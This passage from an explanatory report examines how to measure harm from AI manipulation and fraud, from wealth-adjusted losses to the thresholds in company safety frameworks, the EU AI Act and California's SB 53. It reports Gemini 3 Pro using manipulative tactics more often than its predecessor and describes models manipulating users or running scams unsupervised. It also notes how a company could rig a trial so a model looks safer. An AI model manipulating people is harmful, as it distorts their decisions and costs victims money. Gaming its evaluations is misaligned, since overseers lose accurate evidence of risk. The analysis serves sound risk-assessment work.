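An evaluator could still combine these sources, using real conversations to estimate the rate of manipulative replies, experiments to estimate the share of people who act on them, and case files to estimate the size of the losses. If the three estimates were typically wrong by factors of 10, 5 and 3, and the errors were independent, the product of the estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of about 20. A comparison between two models could be more accurate, because a case file that exaggerates losses would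 exaggerate them for both. That advantage disappears if one model targets a kind of person missing from all the sources.

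## How can losses of money and other harms be compared?

Dollars are convenient for adding up losses but a poor measure of how badly a loss hurts someone. A $500 loss can take all of a poor household's savings and leave it unable to pay the rent. A household with $5 million could lose $50,000, a hundred times as much, and still have 99% of its money.

A small loss of money can harm one person more than a large loss harms another. In *Invisible Harms* (Skidmore, Halkon and colleagues, 2026), someone who supports fraud victims describes a client who lost £100,000 with no effect on their health, and a single mother who lost £50, all she had, and couldn't feed her baby for the rest of the month. *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime* (2025), a study from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, quotes one victim who borrowed money for food after losing £75 and another who lost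 £40,000 and could afford it. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often a small loss does more harm than a large one.

### Loss as a share of wealth

Dividing each loss by the victim's savings can change which cases form the tail. Suppose that 100 people lose money to the same scam:

| Number of victims | Savings of each | Loss of each | Share of savings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% |
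| 3 | $25,000 | $20,000 | 80% |
| 5 | $500 | $500 | 100% |
| 90 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

The 5% of victims who lost the most dollars are the two rich victims and the three who lost $20,000. The 5% who lost the largest share of their savings are the five who lost $500. The rich victims account for 58% of the money lost, but they lost no larger a share of their savings than the 90 people who lost $100.

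Losses measured as shares of savings are also easier to average. Unless people borrow, they can't lose more than 100% of their savings, so one enormous case can't dominate the average. But researchers need to know what each victim owned as well as what they lost.

A share of savings can also exaggerate a loss. A student with $20 in the bank and generous parents could lose all of it without much harm. Economists often assume instead that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have, for example by using this formula:

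harm = ln(resources ÷ (resources − loss))

If the poor household's resources are its $500 in savings plus a month's income of $1,500, its loss is about 29 times as harmful as the rich household's. Counting a year's income of $20,000 instead reduces that to about 2.5 times. The shorter period makes more sense for a household that has to pay rent next week and can't borrow. A much longer period matters for older people, who may have no working years left to earn the money back.

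Refunds widen the gap between rich and poor. In the Home Office study, victims in higher social grades lost £8,527 on average and recovered 25% of it, while those in lower grades lost £4,161 and recovered 9%.

### Do people who lose more suffer more?

Many fraud victims suffer in ways that their financial losses don't measure. The Home Office study surveyed 2,450 people who had reported fraud or cyber crime. Their median loss was only £100, but 73% felt stress, 37% had trouble sleeping or felt fatigued, and 3% had suicidal thoughts. Of those who became depressed, 39% were still depressed when interviewers called them, 9 to 22 months after they reported the crime.

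The sum lost is a weak guide to this distress. Skidmore and colleagues analysed 2,860 fraud victims from the Crime Survey for England and Wales and found that those who lost more had a greater number of emotional reactions. If the analysis used the whole sample, its results imply that the sum explained only about 6% of the variation between victims. In their own smaller survey, the researchers asked victims how much the fraud had affected their finances, and the answers explained about 21% of the variation in the number of symptoms. The two analyses counted different symptoms, and distressed people may rate their financial damage as worse. Still, we would expect this difference if the effect of a loss depends on what the victim can afford.

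Modic and Anderson (2015), in *It's All Over but the Crying*, surveyed readers of a BBC website, 1,366 of whom had lost something to internet fraud. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the emotional impact at 5.1 on average and the impact on their budget at 2.6. Pyramid schemes and fake share tips did the most financial damage, while romance scams had the greatest emotional impact. An evaluator could therefore rank types of scam differently by money and by distress, even though the two ratings were strongly correlated.

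Sarriá, Recio and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Fraud, Mental Health, and Quality of Life*, report a survey in Madrid which found that mental health problems were 1.62 times as common among fraud victims whose family finances had suffered severely as among people with no experience of fraud. Victims whose finances had suffered little or not at all had about the same rate as non-victims. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe this survey as finding poorer mental health among fraud victims regardless of the financial loss. Their review of 21 studies, *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, concludes that distress depends more on emotional manipulation and betrayal than on the size of the loss, but the Madrid results don't support that conclusion.

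Other evidence links distress to financial loss. *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing* (2021), from the British consumer organisation Which?, found that victims who didn't get their money back rated their life satisfaction about half a point lower on a 0–10 scale than victims who did. Among victims who lost nothing, the scam's effect on life satisfaction was too small to distinguish from zero. The research director of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, says in InvestmentNews' *Fraud does serious damage to investors* that the emotional impact is proportional to the loss.

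Severe distress seems to be more common in the costliest frauds. In the Home Office study, the category covering investment, pension, charity and some other frauds had a mean loss of £45,599. In this category, 14% of victims had suicidal thoughts, nearly five times the rate among all victims, although the figure comes from only 84 people. So a tail measure based on money would probably include some of the people who suffer most but leave out others who lost little.

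These results may not carry over to AI manipulation that nobody notices. Much of a fraud victim's shame and sense of betrayal begins when they learn of the deception. A chatbot user who never finds out may avoid that distress but can still lose money or make a bad decision.

### Weighting crimes by prison sentences

Criminologists have a similar problem when they add up different crimes, because a simple count treats a theft from a shop and a murder as equal. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud introduced in 2016, uses prison sentences as weights:

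harm score = sum over all offence types of (number of offences × days in prison)

The days come from the starting point in the sentencing guidelines, the sentence a judge begins with before adjusting for the details of the case. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*, the index's creators wanted weights that were democratic, reliable and cheap to use. Actual sentences also depend on the offender's record, which doesn't affect how badly the victim was hurt. The Office for National Statistics bases its own index on the sentences courts actually pass, and the two indexes can produce substantially different priorities from the same crimes.

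The Cambridge index leaves out offences that the police find only by looking for them. Otherwise, an area would look more dangerous whenever its police searched harder. A count of AI manipulation could have the same bias against a company that searches its conversations thoroughly.

With a single weight for each type of offence, a £50 fraud counts the same as a £50,000 one. The Sentencing Council's guidelines for England and Wales do set longer sentences for larger sums, but sentences rise much more slowly than losses. For tax fraud by the most culpable offenders, the starting point is three years for £50,000, five years for £300,000 and seven years for £1 million, so a sum 20 times as large brings a starting point only 2.3 times as long.

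Such weights make the tail much lighter, so the largest losses would make up much less of the total harm. If harm is proportional to the loss raised to a power g, and losses have a tail index of a, the harm scores have a tail index of a ÷ g. The three starting points imply that g is about 0.28, so a tail index of 1.2 for money would become about 4.2 for harm. Starting points for the least culpable offenders rise faster with the sum. They imply that g is about 0.6, which would give a tail index of 2. But sentences also reflect blame, and courts can't imprison someone for 60 years for stealing 20 times as much as someone who got three years. The guidelines are therefore weak evidence that a £1 million loss is only 2.3 times as bad as a £50,000 loss.

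Judges can also look beyond the sum lost when they set a sentence. KBW Chambers' *Eugene Cross represents the CPS in Court of Appeal case* (2026) describes an offender who defrauded an 84-year-old woman of £1,500. The sum alone pointed to 36 weeks in prison, but the victim described effects that had lasted more than a year, and the appeal court upheld a sentence of three years, which is the starting point for a £50,000 tax fraud.

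### Putting a price on distress

Governments also convert other harms into money. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, estimate for the Home Office that the average fraud against an individual in England and Wales costs society £2,884. Only £1,008 of this is money taken from the victim, and emotional harm adds £613. The rest includes lost work, health care, policing and what banks spend on preventing and dealing with fraud. They calculate the emotional harm with a method from health economics:

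cost = likelihood × reduction in quality of life × duration in years × value of a healthy year

The value of a healthy year is £70,000 in 2022 prices. If one victim in ten became depressed, and depression reduced their quality of life by 15% for two months, the average cost would be £175 per victim. Cornwell and Watkins include only fear, anxiety and depression, so they expect their figure to be too low.

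Which? got a much higher figure by estimating how much extra income would make up for a victim's lower life satisfaction. Its average was £2,509 per victim, compared with a financial loss of about £600 among those who lost money. But the 95% confidence interval runs from £438 to £4,732, which includes Cornwell and Watkins's £613. The monetary value of distress may therefore be anywhere from less than the money lost to several times as much.

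Neither figure gives much information about the worst cases. Cornwell and Watkins assume that losses above £40,000 average £60,000, which in a Pareto distribution would mean a tail index of 3. The estimate for the largest losses of older Americans is much lower, about 1.5, which would put the average at £120,000. Their emotional costs also leave out suicide. If one victim in 10,000 died by suicide and lost 40 healthy years, that would add £280 to the average cost per victim, increasing the £613 by almost half. Non-financial harm can also have an important tail, which a survey that asks people to rate their distress from 1 to 10 can't measure.

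### Small effects on many people

Some harms are too small to measure in any one person but large in total. Suppose a model persuades 0.5% of voters to switch from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by one percentage point. If the margin would otherwise have been equally likely to fall anywhere between a 10-point win and a 10-point defeat, the model has a 5% chance of changing the winner.

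A tail measure of harm per person would miss this. The worst-affected 1% of voters would include everyone who switched, but they would have suffered nothing worse than casting a different vote. By that measure, a model that emptied one person's savings account would look far more dangerous. Measuring harm per election gives the opposite result. If the model has a 5% chance of changing the winner, the worst 1% of outcomes are all elections that it decided.

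Expected harm also accounts for the effect on elections, because halving the number of voters who switch halves the chance of changing the winner. Velez and colleagues found a 1-point effect on a hypothetical vote, which was too small for their experiment to distinguish statistically from zero, but a real effect of that size could decide a close election.

The harm from a changed election result is harder to judge, since roughly half the voters may welcome it. Effects can also cancel out. If a model manipulates equal numbers of voters towards each candidate, the result stays the same, although the model has bypassed the reasoning of everyone who switched. A count of manipulated people would include all of these voters, even though a measure of outcomes would record no harm.

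Damage to trust is also diffuse. In the Home Office study, 48% of victims said the crime had affected their trust in other people a great deal or a fair amount. Bai and colleagues include a Chinese survey that linked fraud to a later fall in people's general trust in others. Some of the harm falls on people and organisations that were never victims, such as an honest charity whose letters go unanswered.

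### Can many small harms outweigh one grave harm?

Philosophers disagree about whether to add up harms to different people when comparing a slight harm to each of millions of people with the ruin of one. Their answers support different measures of harm, and better data can't settle the disagreement.

The case for adding up losses can proceed in small steps. It seems worse for three people to lose $50,000 each than for one similar person to lose $100,000. It seems worse still for nine people to lose $25,000 each. After 17 such steps, about 129 million people lose 76 cents each. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, has to conclude that this last outcome is worse than one person losing $100,000. Adding up losses in this way supports using expected loss as the measure, preferably with losses adjusted for wealth.

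Many people find that conclusion hard to accept. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the rescuers shouldn't wait, however large the audience, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the man's. By the same reasoning, nobody who loses 76 cents has a complaint nearly as serious as that of the person who loses $100,000. This supports looking at the largest individual losses.

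But people regularly accept tiny risks of disaster for small benefits, such as when they drive to a shop to save a few dollars. Each of the 129 million people would sensibly accept a 1 in 129 million chance of losing $100,000 to avoid a certain loss of 76 cents. Before anyone knows who the victim will be, they would all choose one person's ruin over a small loss for everyone. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to judge a risk before or after the victim is known.

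A compromise is to let smaller harms outweigh a larger one only if they are serious enough to be comparable with it. Many people losing half their savings could then outweigh one person losing everything, but no number of 76-cent losses could. This supports counting the people whose losses exceed some level of severity, or calculating expected loss from those cases alone. The level is difficult to choose because a loss just below it would not count at all.

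Another approach counts every harm but gives extra weight to people who end up worse off. If victims start with similar wealth, one simple way to do this is to raise each loss to a power g above 1 before adding. Changing g also connects the three measures. When g is 0, every victim counts equally, which is frequency. When g is 1, the total is proportional to expected loss. As g increases, the largest loss matters more and more. Here are the scores for the three imaginary models, where A takes $50 from each of 2,000 people, B takes $1,000 from each of 200, and C takes $150,000 from one:

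| Power g | Model A | Model B | Model C | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 200 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 14,000 | 6,300 | 390 | A |
| 1 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | B |
| 1.5 | 710,000 | 6.3 million | 58 million | C |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Model A is worst whenever g is below about 0.77, a range that includes both values from the sentencing guidelines. Model C is worst whenever g is above about 1.06, so even slight extra weight for large losses makes C worse than B. If the victims differ in wealth, priority for the worst off could favour a poor person who lost $50 over a rich one who lost $150,000, and it would be wrong to base the weights only on the size of the loss.

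All of these views judge manipulation by its results. On another view, manipulation wrongs people whatever the outcome, which supports counting cases of manipulation rather than losses. If the attempt itself is wrong, the right measure is propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative tactics. If manipulation wrongs people only when it bypasses their reasoning, the count should include only attempts that work and exclude people whom the model persuaded honestly.

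Such a count still needs weighting, because manipulating someone into giving up their home seems a more serious wrong than manipulating them into buying a sandwich. Many people who hold this view also reject trade-offs between victims, and would say that a company may not manipulate one user even to prevent two others from being manipulated. The count is therefore better suited to setting a limit on a model's behaviour than to weighing its harms against its benefits.

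## Which measures do safety frameworks and laws use?

Most definitions of harmful manipulation in safety frameworks and laws combine at least two of frequency, expected loss and worst losses, and few include a number for any of them. Small differences in wording can therefore change which harms trigger safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's threshold, phrase by phrase

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one of the few that include a capability threshold for manipulation. To reach it, a model has to meet every part of the definition:

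| Wording | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "systematically" | How reliably the model changes people | The share of people |
| "substantially" | How far it changes them | The size of the change |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Attitudes and actions | Whether a change in only one is enough |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Effects on important decisions | Which decisions |
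| "over the course of interactions with the model" | Influence through direct contact | How long the contact lasts |
| "additional expected harm" | Average harm above a baseline | The population and the period |
| "at severe scale" | A minimum level of harm | The amount |

"Systematically and substantially" apparently requires a model's effects to be both frequent and large. If a model moved most users' opinions by two points, the effect would be systematic but not substantial. A model that financially ruined one user in 10,000 would affect those users substantially, but hardly systematically, so it could do severe harm and still fall short of the threshold. With 100 million users, it would ruin 10,000 people, and if each lost $150,000, the total would be $1.5 billion.

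One way to avoid this result is to apply "systematically" within a particular context. If a model ruined half of its users who were in debt, its effect would be systematic within that group, even if the group were a tiny share of all users. The framework doesn't list the contexts that Google DeepMind has identified, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them is that narrow.

The second half of the definition combines an average with a minimum severity, and it can be read in two ways. Suppose one model costs 10 million people $100 each in a year, while another has a 1% chance of causing a single $100 billion loss. Both have an expected loss of $1 billion. If "severe scale" describes the expected total, the two models are equally close to the threshold. But if it describes the events that count towards that total, the first model's $100 losses may not count.

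The threshold also applies only to misuse, meaning that someone has to use the model to manipulate people. A chatbot that manipulated its users without anyone intending it would fall outside the definition, however much the users lost. Fake news articles or celebrity videos produced by a model would probably also fall outside it if the people who saw them never interacted with the model.

Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. That is a fair reason to leave out a number at first, but without one, two evaluators could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

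### Additional to what?

"Additional" harm means harm above a baseline without generative AI. This baseline prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose each new model adds $200 million to yearly losses, and a company treats $1 billion as severe. The fifth model would reach that threshold when compared with a world without generative AI, but no model would reach it if the company compared each one only with its predecessor.

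Nobody can observe a world without generative AI any more. Losses from before chatbots are a poor substitute, since fraud also changes for other reasons. Google DeepMind's experiments used a set of cards with written arguments as the baseline. Without generative AI, people would still meet human salespeople and con artists, who are presumably more persuasive than cards. The experiments may therefore overstate how much a model adds to a single conversation, but they don't measure how many more conversations it makes possible.

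Google DeepMind also uses a different baseline once a model has reached the threshold. In deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it treats the risk added by its own release as likely to be low. A model could therefore cause severe additional harm compared with no generative AI, but little compared with its rivals. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding one model achieves little if criminals can easily use another. But if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

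### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google applied the same definition to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It compared the model's odds ratios for changed beliefs, donations and petition signatures with an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level. The results did not come near the alert threshold, so Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. It did not give a figure for the alert threshold or explain how it combined the odds ratios.

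The cybersecurity results in the same report are easier to check than the manipulation results. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then looked at 13 more realistic challenges, and the model couldn't complete any of them from start to finish. These results show roughly what kind of performance crosses the alert threshold and why Google decided the model was still some way from the critical level. There was no second, more realistic test for manipulation.

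Google also measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics. It used them more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. This had little effect on Google's conclusion, because the threshold concerns what a model can do when someone misuses it, and Google saw no sign that the extra tactics made the model more effective. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. This rate also measures frequency, so a low figure could still include a few very dangerous replies.

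The company also noted that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. That comparison is useful if the earlier models were clearly below the threshold, but the framework's definition uses a different one, and comparing each model with earlier ones can hide a trend. If each new model raised the odds ratio by 15%, a small study might never detect the change from one model to the next, yet the ratio would about double in five generations.

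Google's policy is to treat a model as possibly dangerous if the evidence can't rule out that it has reached a critical level. Google's small, low-stakes test couldn't rule out rare, severe manipulation. The verdict therefore depended on an expert judgement, which may well be right, that a model with modest effects on opinions and small donations in the test would not do severe harm elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a much longer assessment of manipulation. The part that compares the model with the critical level is about 11 pages long, roughly twice the length of the equivalent part for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report's separate chapters on how well the company's safeguards prevent misuse cover cyberattacks and weapons, but have no section on manipulation.

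### Harm below the threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. The company set one level for weapons and another for models that might evade human oversight. It set none for manipulation, although it may add more levels later.

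Google's framework treats any model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk. A model that cost millions of people modest sums could require no further action under the framework, although Google's other safety policies might still apply. The alert threshold gives early warning of severe harm but doesn't track lesser harm.

A lower level would be useful only if evaluators could tell the two kinds of harm apart. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new levels but notes that the company doesn't explain how significant harm from weapons differs from severe harm. The commentary also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. Both criticisms apply more strongly to manipulation, where the number of deaths is a less obvious measure of severity.

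Google DeepMind also considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events", among other factors, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If past data suggest that people often try to misuse models with a given capability, the safeguards need to be stronger. This is close to how an insurer uses past claims, but Google DeepMind gives no formula for combining incidence and severity and no source for the data.

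Records of past incidents could be badly misleading about manipulation, because most victims don't report fraud and many can't tell whether a scammer used AI. If a company took a short list of known incidents as evidence of low risk, it would relax its safeguards most where harm was hardest to detect. Past records also can't show how people will use a capability that no earlier model had.

### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

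OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion based mainly on frequency. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, a model would have reached the highest risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. "Almost anyone" implies a success rate near 100%, but the definition set no minimum for what people would lose.

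In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework. The framework's second version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

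The new criteria give more weight to sudden disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FTC's upper estimate of total losses from consumer fraud in the United States in 2024 was $196 billion. Even if a model had been responsible for all of that fraud, the losses would barely have met OpenAI's threshold for economic damage.

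There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. A company may have to withhold a model that reaches one of these thresholds, so each threshold needs a clear and reliable test, and persuasion lacks one. Political persuasion also works gradually, which gives other people time to respond. Velez and colleagues found a very small effect after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which supports this view.

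The argument is weaker for harm to individuals. Someone who has sent their savings to a criminal usually can't get them back, even if the criminal spent months winning their trust. Slow harm is easier to correct only if somebody notices it, and users often approve of conversations that distort their judgement. The difficulty of measuring harm is a good reason not to set a precise threshold yet, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

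Google DeepMind, by contrast, keeps its threshold for manipulation but recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. The company raised the recommended level slightly in version 3.1 of its framework, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

### Scams, codewords and other companies' measures

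Most other companies had no threshold for manipulation at the end of 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion among their main risks. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon did not. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but considered it too poorly understood to make commitments about.

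Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no category for manipulation, but it covers one of the most costly forms. Its cybersecurity category includes large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from scams, fraud and extortion on a large scale. It gives the example of pig butchering, in which criminals build a relationship with a victim over weeks or months before stealing their money through a fake investment.

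Meta's criteria for including a risk are almost the same as OpenAI's. The harm must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta leaves harms that unfold gradually to its other safety processes. Pig butchering scams are slow, so Meta presumably counts the losses as irremediable. Similar criteria can therefore lead to different results, depending on whether a company has political persuasion or fraud in mind.

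To measure the risk, Meta asks whether AI would let criminals run such scams for significantly less money or time. This is mainly a measure of frequency. If the cost of approaching a target fell from $10 to $1, a gang with $10,000 could approach 10,000 people instead of 1,000. If the success rate and the loss per victim stayed the same, total losses would be ten times as large. Cost is easier to measure than harm, and measuring it doesn't put anyone at risk. But the measure could miss a model that increased the loss per victim without making scams cheaper to run.

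Meta doesn't specify how large a financial loss must be to count as significant, or how much cheaper a scam has to become. It plans to identify the main obstacles scammers face and to set thresholds for the abilities that would remove them. It already has a numerical threshold for attacks on computer networks, where a model that scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge, doesn't exceed the lowest risk level.

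xAI, the company behind the Grok models, uses a measure of pure frequency. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the results of a game in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself. The attacker loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and the company concluded that the model's powers of persuasion did not pose a significant risk.

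That is weak evidence, because the opponent was a small model and saying a codeword has no real consequences for it. xAI describes the danger as large-scale disinformation and damage to how society forms its beliefs, which a word game hardly tests. A model could be bad at steering someone towards a particular word and still be good at winning a lonely person's trust, yet xAI treats failure at this simple game as reassuring.

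A company's main framework may no longer show everything it assesses. According to the GovAI commentary, OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate frameworks to meet their legal duties in California and the European Union. This matters for manipulation because California and the EU treat it very differently.

### "Significant harm" in EU law

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when:

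1. the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
2. they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
3. the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

These conditions resemble the chain from attempt to success to loss, but the Act doesn't require multiplying the links together. A regulator doesn't have to show that a system harms people often or that its average effect is bad. In principle, significant harm to one person could be enough, even if millions of others benefited. The distortion can be the system's purpose or its effect, so unintended manipulation isn't automatically exempt. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation also requires significant harm.

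The Act doesn't set a monetary threshold for "significant" harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that depends on the case, including the severity and scale of the harm, how it accumulates, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people are. The imaginary model C, which takes $150,000 from one person, would probably meet this condition. Model A, which takes $50 from each of 2,000 people, is harder to classify. Few of its victims suffer significant harm individually, but the Act also protects groups, and the victims lose $100,000 in total.

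This flexibility suits harms that are hard to measure in money, such as distress or a damaged relationship. But a company can't easily know in advance whether a system is legal, and two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same losses.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has refused. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it removed from its own framework.

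The Code's definition covers small effects on many people and large effects through a few powerful people. A model that persuaded 0.5% of voters to switch could qualify, and so could one that manipulated a finance minister. A model that ruined a few hundred lonely people might not, because they are neither a large population nor high-stakes decision-makers. The ban in Article 5 could still apply in that case.

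The Code also requires companies to divide each risk into tiers. METR reports that the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, although companies may also use its propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A threshold of "severe scale" isn't measurable by itself. A company could set an internal figure for it, but outsiders couldn't check the result unless the company published that figure.

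### A billion dollars in a single incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a numerical minimum for severity. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if there is a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

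In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or certain serious crimes. These crimes include theft by false pretences, which means obtaining property through deception, so a model that ran scams on its own could qualify. A model that wrote messages for a human scammer probably wouldn't, because the scammer would be directing it. A model that swung an election or gave ruinous but lawful financial advice wouldn't qualify either.

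The requirement for a single incident excludes most fraud even when a model commits it alone. Suppose that models acting without supervision defraud 50,000 people in a year, and that each victim loses $40,000, about the average in complaints to the FBI that mention AI. The total is $2 billion, twice the legal minimum. SB 53 doesn't define a single incident, and the result depends on how one divides the total. If 500 criminal gangs had set up the scams, the possibilities would include:

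| What counts as one incident | Number of incidents | Average loss per incident | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each victim's loss | 50,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Each gang's scams | 500 | $4 million | No |
| All the scams that exploit one fault in a model | 1 | $2 billion | Yes |

The first two interpretations seem closer to the ordinary meaning of "incident". Under either of them, the definition measures the worst case and gives no weight to frequency. The losses could grow a hundredfold, to $200 billion a year, without counting as a catastrophic risk if they came from more scams of the same size, but a single scam that cost $1.1 billion would qualify.

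The third interpretation would apply most naturally when many losses share a technical cause. For example, a faulty update might lead a model to deceive 600,000 users on the same day, costing each $2,000. No individual loss would be large, but the total would be $1.2 billion, and one could reasonably call it a single incident. If the same fault harmed the same number of people over three years, it would be harder to justify calling it one incident, even though the victims would be no better off.

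Deaths raise the same problem. If a chatbot's manipulation contributed to 60 suicides in different places over a year, they would probably count as 60 incidents with one death each. Even if they counted as one incident, they might fail the test, because the law also requires the model to have done one of the things on its list.

There are good reasons to limit a law on catastrophes to single incidents. Almost any product with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to $1 billion in scattered losses over a year. Adding up those losses would require uncertain estimates like those that make total fraud losses hard to measure. A single disaster is easier to recognise and to trace to a model. Ordinary laws against fraud and unfair business practices still apply to smaller losses.

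But those laws usually deal with one offender or one company at a time. They don't require an AI developer to estimate, before releasing a model, how much it will add to total fraud. Losses reported to the FBI in complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million in 2025, and the true total is probably well above $1 billion. A developer could leave such losses out of its assessment of catastrophic risk and still comply with SB 53, as long as no single incident was likely to exceed the limit.

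## How would a capability threshold work under each measure?

A company could base its capability threshold for manipulation on success rate, expected loss or tail loss, and each version would respond to different changes in a model. The harm that a model adds in a year is:

added harm = (contacts × success rate × average loss, with the model) − (contacts × success rate × average loss, without it)

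Success here means that the person loses money. Suppose that without the model, scammers contact 10 million people a year, succeed with 0.1% of them and take an average of $5,000 from each victim. That makes 10,000 victims and a total loss of $50 million. The model could add another $50 million in several ways:

| | Contacts | Success rate | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10 million | 0.1% | $5,000 | $50 million |
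| Twice as many contacts | 20 million | 0.1% | $5,000 | $100 million |
| Twice the success rate | 10 million | 0.2% | $5,000 | $100 million |
| Twice the average loss | 10 million | 0.1% | $10,000 | $100 million |
| All three up by 26% | 12.6 million | 0.126% | $6,300 | $100 million |

A success-rate threshold detects only changes in the success rate, and a severity or tail threshold detects only changes in the size of losses. Tests of single conversations cannot detect a rise in the number of contacts, because they start after contact has been made. Several small changes together are also easy to miss. In the last row, the total loss doubled, but an evaluator looking for a doubling of either the success rate or the average loss would find neither.

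The factors can reinforce or offset each other. Doubling all three would add $350 million in losses. But if scammers used the model to reach another 10 million people and none of them fell for the scam, the success rate would halve and the model would add no losses.

### A threshold for success rate

A frequency threshold could read: "In a randomised trial, the share of people who give up money is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than in the control group." A single experiment with small stakes could provide the evidence. With 1,000 people in each group, if 10% of the control group and 20% of those who talked to the model gave up a bonus, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 7 to 13 percentage points.

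That is a fairly narrow error, and experts also seem to agree more about success rates than about the other factors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on small businesses. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the probability that each step of an attack would succeed. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other figures have no upper limit.

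But the narrow margin of error applies to bonuses, not savings. In the example, only one contact in 1,000 ends in a loss, so a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Evaluators would have to use an easier outcome instead, and nobody knows how a 10-point increase in the trial would translate into real losses.

A frequency threshold would miss any increase in the number of contacts or the size of losses. It could also miss targeting, because a model that ruined half of the most vulnerable 2% of users and nobody else would raise the overall rate by only one percentage point.

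A company could make its model look safer by comparing it with an unusually persuasive control, recruiting sceptical participants or keeping the conversations short. It could also run a small trial and count a statistically insignificant result as a pass. With 100 people in each group, the trial would miss a true increase of 10 points about half the time. Under a better rule, the model would pass only if the whole confidence interval were below 10 points. A model with a true effect of 5 points would pass 92% of the time with 1,000 people in each group, but only 19% of the time with 100, so the company would have a reason to run the larger trial.

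### A threshold for expected loss

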